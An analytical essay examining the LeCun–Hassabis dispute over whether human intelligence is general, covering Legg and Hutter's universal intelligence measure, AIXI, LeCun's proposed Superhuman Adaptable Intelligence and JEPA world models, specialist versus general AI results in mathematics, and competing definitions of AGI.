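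But being slow doesn't make something specialized. Computers of the early 1950s were general-purpose machines, even though they did roughly a thousand operations a second, about a million times fewer than a laptop.

LeCun would do better to argue that the brain's efficiency is uneven. If each of the brain's 10^14 synapses carried just one signal a second, the brain would perform 10^14 small operations a second, many of which help people see, move and understand speech. But a person can do only about one step of long division a second, and can't use the rest of the brain to speed it up. In this sense the brain is specialized, unlike a laptop, which uses the same processor for photographs and long division.

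Even so, LeCun allowed people unlimited pens and paper when he granted that they are Turing complete. Those are tools, and it is hard to see why a person may use them but not a laptop. Someone with a laptop doesn't have to carry out a program by hand, so most of the inefficiency disappears. The difficult part is then thinking of the right program, and we can't infer how good people are at that from either Turing completeness or the brain's slowness at arithmetic.

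### Are people universal explainers?

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of the theory of quantum computing, thinks people have no such limits. In his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, he calls people "universal explainers", meaning that they can understand anything that can be understood. This goes further than Hassabis's claim because it covers understanding as well as learning.

Deutsch also starts from Turing. A universal computer can imitate any physical process, including the thinking of an alien or an AI. A person with enough time and memory could in principle do the same computation, so he concludes that no other mind could have a kind of understanding that people can't have. Other minds might be faster or remember more, but people can make up for that with machines. He also argues that the ability to create explanations is all or nothing, so a creature that can explain things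 by making guesses and criticizing them has no built-in limit on what it can explain.

The argument from computation doesn't show that people can understand everything they can compute. A person could in theory work through Stockfish's program by hand and play better chess than Carlsen, yet have no idea why any of the moves were good. Imitating a superior mind with pen and paper might bring no more understanding. Deutsch could answer that the person could study the moves and find an explanation. That may be true, but the argument then depends on whether human explanation has limits, which was the original question.

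The history of science is some evidence for Deutsch's view, but it isn't conclusive, for the same reason that people can't prove their own generality by listing the problems they can think about.

Gold's theorem doesn't refute Deutsch either, because he claims only that nothing about people's minds rules out finding every explanation, not that they will find them all. But if a person's thinking is computable, the theorem implies that there are computable patterns this person would never work out from the data alone, even with unlimited time. Someone else could explain such a pattern afterward, although in the worst case the explanation would have to include a complete description of the first person's brain.

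## Universal intelligence, and whether LeCun confused it with general intelligence

Hassabis accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, which has an exact mathematical definition. Shane Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter published that definition in 2007, a few years after Legg suggested the name "artificial general intelligence". Legg later co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, so Hassabis had good reason to know that the two terms mean different things.

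The definition also provides a way to count tasks, which LeCun needs for his claim that people are bad at most of them. It covers every task a computer could generate.

### How the score works

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) collected psychologists' definitions of human intelligence and condensed them into one sentence: intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent can be a person, a dog or a program. On each turn, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, and the agent responds with an action. Legg and Hutter chose rewards because a trainer can't explain a goal to a dog, or to many machines, but can reward them for getting closer to it.

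One of their examples is a game with two coins. The player guesses how many will land heads, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. With fair coins the best guess is always one, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, a good player notices after some rounds and changes the guess.

To get an agent's universal intelligence, multiply its expected reward in each computable environment by a weight, then add up the results:

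Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and the sum runs over all computable environments. An environment can involve chance, as the coin game does, if a computer could calculate the probabilities. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, and it can't exceed 1. The total includes reward from the agent's first action onward, so any reward the agent misses while learning lowers its score.

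K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, and each extra bit halves the weight. No program may be the beginning of another, so the weights add up to at most 1 and scores lie between 0 and 1.

The weights have to be unequal, because a finite total can't be shared equally among infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter gave simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 when k is 1, 2, 3 and 4, but its next number is 58. On an IQ test, 58 would be wrong, and Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that, on average, favors agents that choose the simpler pattern.

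*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence across many environments but rejects this use of Occam's razor. The objection is fair. An agent that has to guess may be wise to try simple explanations first, but it doesn't follow that success in a simple environment is a better sign of intelligence than success in a complicated one.

### A case with two environments

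Suppose there were only two environments, a simple one with K = 3 and a more complex one with K = 10. Their weights would be 1/8 and 1/1,024.

| Agent | Reward in the simple environment | Reward in the complex environment | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist in the simple environment | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1125 |
| Middling at both | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0630 |
| Specialist in the complex environment | 0 | 1 | 0.0010 |

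The specialist in the simple environment easily beats the agent that can cope with both. It would still win with a reward of only 0.51 there, because the simple environment counts 128 times as much as the complex one. So an agent can get a high score without being able to cope with a broad range of environments.

With infinitely many environments, though, most specialists do badly. Legg and Hutter discuss Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. If the rules of chess take 2,000 bits to describe, perfect chess adds at most 2^(−2,000) to a score, a decimal point followed by about 600 zeros. They rank Deep Blue below a very simple learning program that records which actions led to rewards after which observations and usually repeats the best one. They add that Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules changed, while Deep Blue would be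 useless until its engineers reworked it.

The same arithmetic gives almost no weight to most of what people care about. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) criticizes the definition because an agent's score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, even though almost all environments are more complex. The exact cutoff depends on details of the definition, but there has to be one, because the weights add up to a finite total. Treating a patient or running a company surely takes far more than 100 bits to describe. Legg and Hutter could reply that an agent able to learn nearly every simple environment would probably learn many complicated ones too, but the formula doesn't guarantee this.

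### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

Hutter had already described an ideal agent, AIXI, that gets the highest possible score. At each turn it considers every computable environment that could have produced its experience so far. It gives each one a probability, based on the weight 2^(−K) and on how well that environment predicts what has happened. It then works through every possible future for each available action and picks the action with the highest expected total reward.

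AIXI starts out not knowing which environment it is in, and it can make fatal mistakes. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?". Anyone who says yes gets the note. A sensible player soon says yes every time, unaware that the questioner will shoot anyone who says yes in round 13. A player who didn't notice the pattern might say no and survive. AIXI would presumably be shot, because it does best only on average over the environments it might face.

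Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can calculate K for every environment. To confirm that a program is the shortest one for an environment, you would have to run every shorter program and check what it produces. Some of those programs never stop, and Turing proved that no program can always identify which ones. Even if K were known, there would be too many futures to examine. With ten possible actions and ten possible responses per turn, looking 20 turns ahead means comparing 10^40 sequences.

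Hutter (2000), in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence*, constructed a version that can be computed. It does at least as well as any other agent whose program is at most l bits long and runs for at most t steps per turn, but it needs about t × 2^l steps per turn itself. When l is 300, the length of about 38 characters of text, 2^l is larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

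Cruder approximations run on real computers. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) describes one called MC-AIXI-CTW, which replaces the list of all environments with a much smaller family of predictors and samples possible futures at random. It learned tic-tac-toe, a simple kind of poker and a version of Pac-Man without being given the rules.

### The choice of reference machine

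The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so Legg and Hutter had to choose a reference machine, the universal Turing machine that runs the programs. Any such machine can simulate any other using a translation program, so changing machines changes K by no more than the length of the translator. But even a small change in K can change the scores a lot. If a different machine gave the two environments in the table complexities of 10 and 3 instead of 3 and 10, the first specialist's score would fall from 0.1125 to 0.0009, and the other specialist's would rise to 0.125, moving it from last place to first.

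Legg and Hutter knew that changing the reference machine could change how agents rank. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, as long as the machine was simple. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Hutter proved that the effect can be enormous if the choice of machine is unrestricted.

Their method works for any computable way of behaving, even doing nothing. They design a reference machine on which a very short program describes a trap, an environment that runs normally while the agent does nothing but gives zero reward forever once the agent acts. The trap gets nearly all the weight, so doing nothing earns close to the highest possible score.

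An AIXI built on such a machine behaves as if the threat were real. As long as it expects some reward for obeying, it always obeys, so it never learns that the threat is empty. Suppose its task is to predict a string of bits, and the threat is punishment for departing from a method that gets only every third bit right. AIXI will then be right a third of the time, while an agent that tosses a coin will be right half the time. If the method built into its machine is bad enough, AIXI's score on an ordinary reference machine can be arbitrarily close to the lowest possible.

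Leike and Hutter conclude that the scores, which Hutter helped to invent, are "entirely subjective". Nobody has found a principled way to rule out contrived machines, which would be the obvious remedy. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to identify the natural machines by how easily machines can simulate one another, and found that the calculation has no solution. Requiring a short translator doesn't work either, because the rigged machine needs only about 10 extra bits to imitate the ordinary one. This is true even if the trap is strong enough to keep AIXI obedient whenever AIXI expects more than a thousandth of the maximum reward.

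This leaves LeCun without a neutral way to count tasks. People would look close to universal on a machine with short programs for faces, falling objects and gossip, but unintelligent on one with short programs for the odd-and-even rules that people find hard to learn.

### Attempts at a practical test

Ordinary IQ tests don't help much in comparing people with machines. *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011) reports that in 2003 Sanghi and Dowe wrote simple programs that scored about as well on these tests as a person would.

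José Hernández-Orallo had already designed an alternative called the C-Test, which Legg and Hutter describe. People or programs taking it complete sequences of letters, and it grades each question by a version of K that also counts running time and can therefore be computed. The sequence a, d, g, j, which continues with m, has a complexity of 9. The sequence a, a, z, c, y, e, x, which continues with g, has a complexity of 12, because it interleaves two patterns. People's results looked reasonable, but the test only required them to spot patterns, not to act and deal with the consequences.

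Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, tested agents that act. They generated short programs at random in a tiny programming language, let each agent interact with the environments these described, and averaged the rewards. Shorter programs come up more often, so they didn't need to calculate K. More sophisticated learners scored higher than simpler ones, as one would expect, although the choice of language remained a worry. Legg was by then working at DeepMind, which was about a year old.

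### Was Hassabis's charge fair?

LeCun's points on the podcast about chess and other animals were claims about breadth. His remarks there were not about universal intelligence in Legg and Hutter's sense.

LeCun's optic-nerve calculation covers all possible yes-or-no functions of the nerve's signals, but it sets a much harsher standard than universal intelligence because it counts every function equally. Nearly all of these functions have no pattern, and they are the ones that make people look "ridiculously" specialized in his count. The shortest program for a typical function of a million bits is about 2^1,000,000 bits long, so the function would have practically no weight in Legg and Hutter's formula for universal intelligence.

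Hassabis may have been using "universal" loosely, to mean able to solve any problem. His criticism then has some merit, because LeCun concludes that people are specialized from the fact that they can't represent most functions, and a mind could fall far short of solving every problem and still be very broad. But LeCun could make this bad inference without confusing universal intelligence with general intelligence, so the charge of confusion fails.

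Hassabis's meaning of "general" is closer to universal intelligence than anything LeCun said on the podcast. Both cover everything computable, but Hassabis asks what a system could learn eventually, with unlimited time, memory and data, while a universal intelligence score depends on how well the system does along the way. Legg and Hutter raised a strong objection to definitions like Hassabis's 18 years before he defended his. They argued against judging intelligence by what an agent can manage in the very long run, because trying a vast number of solutions might work in the end and "might not require much intelligence at all".

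Legg and Hutter also wrote that much of the human brain is set up to process signals from the human senses, and so it is "quite specialised". LeCun used the same two words in Paris in February 2025. Legg and Hutter thought people might not score much higher than some learning algorithms, but said this was hard to know without experiments.

### The reply from LeCun and his co-authors

In February 2026, Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, replied that people have neither universal intelligence nor the general learning ability that Hassabis described. This settles what LeCun meant, but their reasons are weaker than their claim.

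Universal intelligence is measured on a scale with no threshold for having it, so it isn't clear what it would mean for people to lack it. Even an agent that acts at random scores above zero, because some environments give a full reward whatever the agent does. Other environments never give any reward, so even AIXI scores below 1. People score below AIXI, as does every program that anyone could run.

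Goldfeder and colleagues also reject universal intelligence as a goal for AI. They call it "not feasible", since strong ability across so many tasks would take unlimited resources, and they object that it stresses ability over adaptability. But a limited set of environments determines almost all of an agent's score, and an agent can't do well without learning quickly. Leike and Hutter proved that a computer could come as close as you like to AIXI's score by storing AIXI's early moves in a table. The goal is still out of reach in practice, because the table would be enormous and nobody knows how to work out its contents.

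They also misquote Legg and Hutter, reporting that the two preferred the term "universal intelligence" because human intelligence is "far too limited". In the original, "far too limited" describes the view that a machine is intelligent only when it displays properties people associate with human intelligence.

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that people can't learn everything computable because they have limited time, memory and attention, but Hassabis had explicitly set those limits aside. The conclusion is still right, because no computable learner can learn everything computable.

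That leaves breadth, which is how many kinds of thing someone can do. Goldfeder and colleagues call the abilities of an average educated person "truly remarkable", including planning, fine motor skills and abstract thinking. They then say it is hubris to call such a person general, because the same person can't play chess like a grandmaster or compose a symphony like Beethoven. But being a poor composer doesn't make a person's abilities narrow.

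### What is left to disagree about

A commenter in *yann lecun on agi and ai safety* suggested that a reasonable position close to LeCun's would be a "purely terminological complaint" about the name AGI. Much of the dispute disappears once each man's terms are defined. Both accept that people can do many kinds of tasks, and neither thinks people are near the top of the universal scale.

LeCun and Hassabis still disagree about how much people could learn in practice, given ordinary lifetimes and the tools and teaching available to them. LeCun expects people to do well only on problems that resemble the ones their ancestors faced, while Hassabis expects them to manage most problems that have a pattern to find.

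Researchers could test this by generating environments at random, as Legg and Veness did, keeping the ones that some learning program can master, and measuring how many of those people can master too. *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* describes an early attempt to give people and learning programs the same test, mainly to find out whether the results belonged on one scale. A fuller version would have to generate environments in several programming languages, in case one of them happened to suit people, and let the volunteers take notes and ask for hints. If the volunteers mastered most of the environments in every language, it would be hard to keep calling people specialized. If they mastered only the environments that resembled hunting, conversation or walking through the woods, LeCun would have much stronger evidence than chess provides.

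## LeCun's proposed replacement for AGI: Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

LeCun would rather ask how quickly a system learns than how general it is. In February 2026 he and three co-authors proposed a goal based on that idea, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI). Goldfeder and colleagues defend five positions:

1. Human intelligence is not meaningfully general.
2. An intelligence can be extremely useful without being general.
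3. Neither companies nor academics agree on what AGI means.
4. The existing definitions of AGI are inadequate.
5. The field should aim for SAI instead, which favors self-supervised learning and world models.

The second and third claims are easy to accept, since a calculator is useful without being general and researchers disagree about AGI. But the fifth doesn't follow from the other four, because someone who dislikes the existing definitions of AGI could write a better one.

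Goldfeder and colleagues say that a goal for the field must be feasible, consistent and assessable. A goal is feasible if nothing in theory rules it out. It is consistent if anything it describes as "general" really is general. It is assessable if researchers can measure their progress and work out intermediate steps. The consistency test is mostly about the name, since a definition based on human abilities could pass if researchers just removed the word "general".

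LeCun and his coauthors expect the objection that this is only semantics. They answer that the wording of a whole field's aim matters, because people who believe that humans are general may settle for imitating humans. That could happen, but it didn't at DeepMind, which made AGI its goal and then built AlphaFold to do something no person can do.

In the body of the paper, SAI is "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do", and can also adapt to useful tasks that people can't do. The abstract's definition is weaker, requiring SAI to exceed people only at important things. Under both definitions, the system doesn't need to have every skill already, but it must be able to acquire them, and its performance is measured by how quickly it does so.

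### Self-supervised learning and world models

In self-supervised learning, a program learns by predicting a hidden part of its data from the rest. It might predict a missing word in a sentence and check the prediction against the original, so nobody has to label the data. The program gains broad knowledge this way and then needs fewer examples to learn a particular task. Large language models already learn like this, as Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge, so self-supervised learning doesn't distinguish LeCun's approach from the one he rejects.

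LeCun said in a lecture that a system that can predict the result of an imagined action can use its predictions to plan (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). A robot with a good world model, which makes such predictions, could try out thousands of movements in the model before moving its arm, and might manage a new task without practicing it. This is why Goldfeder and colleagues expect world models to help systems adapt quickly.

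LeCun's preferred design is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA. A JEPA for video turns each frame into a list of numbers, called a representation, and predicts the next representation instead of every pixel of the next frame. When the program learns both steps together, it tends to leave out details that it can't predict, such as exactly how leaves will move in the wind. A robot rarely needs those details. AMI Labs, LeCun's company, says it avoids models that generate the full picture because such details are unpredictable.

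If the program turned every frame into the same list of numbers, its predictions would always be right but useless. Researchers prevent this by adding a penalty during training when the representations are not well spread out.

Goldfeder and colleagues correctly say that SAI doesn't require any specific architecture. A language model that learns a new task from a few examples in its prompt also adapts, and does so in seconds. So using speed of learning as the measure gives no reason to prefer world models over language models until someone compares how fast they learn.

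### What AMI Labs has built

According to IBM, AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the investment. That would give the new investors, who include Nvidia, Samsung and Jeff Bezos's investment company, a little under 23 percent of the company.

*H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the company's first systems, which LeCun helped to develop. The system stacks several JEPAs, and each step at one level covers twice as much time as a step at the level below. With three levels, a step at the top covers four basic steps, so a 40-step plan takes only 10 steps at the top, and errors have fewer chances to build up. The top level plans a route to the goal. The first state it predicts becomes the target for the level below, and so on down to the bottom level, which chooses the movements.

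In one test, a simulated four-legged robot had to get through a maze to a goal shown in a picture. A model with one level succeeded 18 percent of the time, and a model with three levels succeeded 73 percent of the time with less computation. The higher levels retained the robot's location but not the position of its legs, which changes too quickly to predict far ahead. A rival design that also planned at three time scales, but used the same representation for all of them, did only about half as well.

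Extra levels didn't always help. With a fourth level, success in the maze was 63 percent. Three levels also did badly at a block-pushing task, probably because the recordings were too short to give enough training data. Zhang and colleagues also tested the method on videos of real robots, but they only compared its plans with the recordings, and no robot carried them out.

In *CriticJEPA*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), a team led from Tsinghua University, then found a weakness in how the system plans. They ran the same trained model three times on the same 50 maze tasks. It solved 68, 80 and 68 percent of them, but 92 percent were solved in at least one run, and almost half had different outcomes across runs. The planner gradually adjusts its actions to improve the predicted result. After about ten rounds, the predicted results kept improving but the real ones didn't, because the planner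 was finding actions whose results the model predicted wrongly. The model was better at choosing among sensible plans proposed by another network, and planning this way solved more tasks with less computation.

Meta, LeCun's former employer, has gone further with real robots. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained one world model on 15,022 hours of video from 12 types of robot. The model's prediction errors fell predictably as the researchers used more computing power, and larger versions were better at grasping and lifting objects with a real arm. Versions with fewer than 2 billion parameters often opened the gripper by accident and dropped the object. French Tech Journal's *AMI + JEPA* (2026) wrongly attributes this work to AMI, but it also reports that Mahmoud Assran, a senior researcher on the project, has joined AMI.

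LeCun has also applied the idea to text. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) compared how text models and image models represent the same things. A text JEPA with 109 million parameters represented them more like the image models did than any language model tested, including one about 660 times its size. That is impressive for such a small model, but the comparison doesn't measure how quickly it can learn a new task.

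The main results are success rates, prediction errors and similarities between models. They make JEPA look promising for robots, but they don't show how AMI's systems would score on LeCun's proposed measure, or whether they would beat a language model on it. AMI has also said little about products. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Rabbat, AMI's vice president for world models, said in September that the company was in a "research and building phase".

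### The case for specialists

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that AI must embrace specialization, and they give several reasons. The simplest is that a system with limited resources should concentrate them on a few tasks.

This is true if the tasks have nothing in common. But suppose that learning to do each task well takes 10 units of training on the task itself and 90 units on things that many tasks share, such as language and logic. Training ten specialists would take 1,000 units. Training a single system that learned the shared part once would take 190, leaving 810 to make it better at all ten tasks.

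Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning related tasks together can help, but they warn of "negative transfer", where learning one task makes a system worse at another. The blog post *Intelligence is not general*, by drawanowl, emphasizes this problem and calls generality "actively counterproductive" in some cases. For example, suppose a model has one adjustable number, which should be 1 for the first task and −1 for the second, and its error is the square of the number's distance from the right value. Two separate models can get both tasks exactly right, but a single shared model has the lowest total error when the number is 0, which gives an error of 1 on each task.

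If the shared model has two adjustable numbers (parameters) and its input identifies the task, it can use one parameter for each task and the conflict disappears. This kind of interference comes from having too few parameters, so it should matter less in a model with hundreds of billions of them.

They also cite proofs that planning is intractable in the worst case. A specialist can avoid the worst cases by handling only a narrow set of situations, but a general system wouldn't have to solve them either. People can't solve them, and they still make useful plans.

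AlphaFold is the paper's best example of a specialist. Hassabis's laboratory, DeepMind, trained it on protein structures that biologists had worked out over decades. Little of what it had to learn is useful for other tasks, and training on the whole internet would have been a poor substitute for that data. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that the AI that folds proteins "should not be the AI that folds our laundry".

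Folding proteins and folding laundry are an unusually favorable example for specialization, because the tasks have little in common except the word "fold". Most office tasks overlap much more, as writing a contract and explaining it to a client do. Even in biology, specialized models are now often built on general ones. According to the news digest Glonce (2026), Google DeepMind built CellGemma, which predicts how cells respond to drugs, on its general-purpose model Gemma 4. This fits the paper's proposal to learn broadly first and adapt afterward, but it also makes the specialized model dependent on a general one.

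### What happened in mathematics

The International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for the best high school students, allows a fairly direct comparison of specialists and generalists. It has six problems worth seven points each.

In 2024 the specialized systems were ahead. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes two systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, which together scored 28 points, one short of a gold medal. People first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the systems took up to three days on some of them, whereas students have nine hours in total.

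A year later, DeepMind entered a version of Gemini, its general-purpose model. Luong and Lockhart (2025) report in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that the model read the problems in ordinary language, kept to the students' time limit and scored 35. Willison noted in a blog post of the same title that an OpenAI model solved the same five problems.

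| Year | System | Points out of 42 | Help with the olympiad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | 28 | Built for mathematics, with problems translated by hand |
| 2025 | Gemini Deep Think | 35 | Extra mathematical training, a collection of good solutions and general hints |
| 2025 | OpenAI's model | 35 | Not optimized for the olympiad, according to OpenAI |
| 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 30 | An ordinary model that anyone can download |

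LeCun could fairly say that the 2025 Gemini was partly a specialist, given its extra training. The general-purpose models publicly available at the time did much worse. *MathArena* (2025) tested them on the same problems, and all scored below 40 percent, or fewer than 17 points.

This defense no longer worked by 2026. Cline, a company that makes a coding tool, gave that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems to eight models. Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* reports that DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheap general-purpose model, passed the 29-point threshold for gold, and that the strongest models had already achieved perfect scores. General models have also moved on to research. Early in 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 solved under 10 percent of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a collection meant to challenge professional mathematicians. The Decoder's *Claude Fable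 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved about 75 percent and Anthropic's newer model solved well over that. In November an Anthropic mathematician used Claude, which also writes code and answers email, to help prove the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics.

The comparison has two weaknesses. Developers spent far more on the general models than anyone has spent on a mathematics specialist, so a specialist with the same budget might still win. The 2024 systems were also partly general. AlphaProof combined a pretrained language model with AlphaZero, a learning method that had already mastered chess, shogi and Go.

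But the budget is part of the explanation. Companies can afford to spend so much on a general model because millions of people will use it for other things, and no one would spend as much on a system that only did mathematics. Goldfeder and colleagues compare specialists and generalists with equal resources, but in practice the generalist usually gets more.

The pattern may extend beyond mathematics. *Atlas* (2026) presents a general world model that World Labs says reconstructs 3D scenes better than specialized systems do. Specialists still have an advantage in chess, because no language model can examine hundreds of millions of positions a second. But a general model can run Stockfish when it needs a chess move, as a person would. Goldfeder and colleagues also want to combine specialists into larger systems, with people engineering the coordination, but a general model can now do that coordination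 itself.

### Does routing count as specialization?

Goldfeder and colleagues respond to the success of general models by arguing that these models are specialized internally. Many large models contain groups of parameters called experts, and a small network called a router selects a few of them to process each token. Goldfeder and colleagues attribute the models' best performance to this specialization.

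The word "experts" is misleading here. The router learns its own way of dividing the work, and nobody assigns one expert to law and another to chemistry. When the French company Mistral looked at which experts its Mixtral model used for texts on different subjects, it found no obvious pattern by topic. The experts also share the rest of the network, including the part that relates the words of a text to one another.

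Even if the experts did divide the work by subject, the model as a whole could still do all of it, so having specialized parts would not make it a specialized model.

Another problem is that no result could disprove Goldfeder and colleagues' prediction. They predict that an AI asked to fold both proteins and laundry won't match a protein specialist unless it "internally recovers specialization". If the combined system does worse, the prediction holds, and if it does equally well, they can say that it must have specialized internally. The prediction therefore doesn't help anyone decide which system to build.

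They could make it testable by defining internal specialization in advance. For example, researchers could find the experts that a model uses most for mathematics, switch them off, and see what else the model can no longer do. If it became just as bad at history and cooking as at mathematics, it wasn't specialized in the relevant sense.

A better test would compare models' performance rather than their internals. Researchers could train two models of the same size with the same training budget, one on mathematics alone and the other on mathematics mixed with code and ordinary text, and give both the same new mathematics problems. If the mixed model did better, the claim that specialists make better use of limited resources would be false for mathematics. Giving both models the same budget would also answer the objection about unequal budgets.

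### Whether SAI is an easier goal than AGI

Goldfeder and colleagues think SAI is more feasible than AGI because a system only has to be able to learn each task, not master them all at once. In Machine Learning Times' *AGI Is Infeasible. Instead, Pursue Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Eric Siegel, a former Columbia professor who helps companies use machine learning, welcomes SAI as a return to narrow AI that tackles one task at a time.

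But a system that could learn any human task would not be narrow in any ordinary sense. Suppose it took a week to become better than people at one job. A company could make a thousand copies, teach each a different job, and have a superhuman workforce a week later. Together the copies would meet most definitions of AGI. Learning one task at a time saves memory, but the hard part is building a system that can learn any human task.

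SAI is in one way more demanding than AGI, because it has to exceed people, not just match them. Taken literally, the definition is impossible to meet, since people already do some tasks perfectly, such as naming the day after Monday. Goldfeder and colleagues presumably mean that SAI should exceed people wherever possible, which is still a very high standard.

SAI is a more feasible goal than learning everything computable, which no program could do. Goldfeder and colleagues admit that it also resembles what Hassabis means by general learning, but they object to calling it general.

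Outside the range of human tasks, SAI only has to learn tasks that have "utility", which excludes countless pointless ones, such as memorizing arbitrary functions. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't defined utility. They mention economic value and agreement within society as possible criteria, but say the choice is largely irrelevant to their argument.

The definition of utility seems to matter, because utility decides which tasks count. If it means economic value, SAI will favor tasks that customers pay for, and a cure for a disease of the very poor might count for little. Usefulness can also take a long time to appear. In 1940 the mathematician G. H. Hardy wrote that nobody had found a warlike purpose for number theory, and armies now use it to encrypt their messages.

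Siegel likes the word "adaptable" and calls the paper a net positive, but he doubts that another buzzword will end the industry's hype. He points out that "superhuman" and "intelligence" still sound like science fiction, which helps startups such as LeCun's raise money.

### Measuring how fast a system learns

Goldfeder and colleagues object to definitions based on performance because the list of possible skills never ends. They prefer speed of learning as the measure. But SAI has to be able to learn any human task, so testing it would also require a sample of tasks, and the choice of sample would affect the result.

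The method of averaging would also affect which system ranks higher. Suppose system A learns chess in 1 hour and driving in 100, while system B takes 20 hours for each. B looks better on the ordinary average, at 20 hours against 50.5. The geometric mean, which is the square root of the two times multiplied together, is 10 hours for A and 20 for B, so A looks twice as fast. Both averages are valid, but the ordinary one gives more weight to slow tasks, while the geometric one treats halving the time as equally valuable on every task.

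Hours may also be the wrong unit. In 2017 AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess and learned to beat the Stockfish of the time in about four hours, which no person could do in a lifetime. But it played millions of games against itself in those hours. Like Stockfish's neural network, it needed far more examples than a person does. A hospital with few records of a rare disease would care about the number of examples, while a company with plenty of data would care about the time or the cost.

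The most serious difficulty with the metric is that it doesn't account for prior knowledge. Someone who speaks Spanish will usually learn Portuguese faster than someone who speaks only Korean, without being any more intelligent. In an extreme case, a laptop can "learn" superhuman chess in the minute it takes to download Stockfish. Goldfeder and colleagues would surely say that this isn't learning, but their one-sentence metric doesn't exclude it. François Chollet's definition of intelligence, which they say is closest to theirs, does account for prior knowledge and experience.

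They also reject Chollet's view that progress should be measured against people, because they consider human performance a poor guide to superhuman ability. But SAI has to exceed humans, so testing for it still requires measuring human performance. Measuring how fast a system learns also requires setting the level it must reach. A system that reaches an average player's level at chess in ten minutes and never improves learns quickly, but it would not meet the definition of SAI.

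## How definitions of AGI treat generality

Apart from universal intelligence, the usual definitions of AGI require far less than the ability to learn everything computable. They use people as the standard, so they have to specify which tasks count and which people to compare machines with.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires an AGI to at least match a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its proficiency at each. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, proposes comparing systems with a sample of adults. In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet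 suggested that intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires new skills. ARC Prize, an organization he co-founded, builds tests around that idea.

| Definition | Tasks that count | People who set the standard | Doing or learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Most economically valuable work | "Humans", with no further detail | Doing |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Mental tasks in ten areas | A well-educated adult | Mostly doing |
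| Burnell and colleagues | Tasks that test ten mental faculties | Adults who finished secondary school | Mostly doing, but learning is one of the ten |
| Chollet's, as ARC Prize applies it | Any skill a human can acquire | Members of the public, in the latest test | Learning |

### OpenAI's definition and the Microsoft contract

OpenAI's definition describes something more like a whole workforce than a person. No ordinary adult would meet it, because no one outperforms accountants, surgeons, pilots and plumbers at all of their jobs.

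Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* defines AGI as AI that employers would choose over a person for almost any job. In early 2026, Todd judged that AI clearly did not meet this definition. Models have improved a great deal since then. People still do most paid work, which suggests that the definition remains unmet, but this is weak evidence because companies can take years to reorganize around a new technology.

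The vague definition became a practical problem when a contract depended on it. Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019 and received rights to what OpenAI called its "pre-AGI technologies". If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology. This gave OpenAI a reason to announce AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute the announcement.

Willison recounts how OpenAI and Microsoft tried to define AGI more precisely. According to press reports in December 2024, the companies had agreed the year before that OpenAI would achieve AGI when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This test is measurable, but it has nothing to do with generality, since a chess program that made enough profit would pass. Hendrycks and colleagues make the same objection, pointing out that the iPhone earns billions without being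 generally intelligent.

In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any announcement of AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified such an announcement or until the end of 2030, whichever came first.

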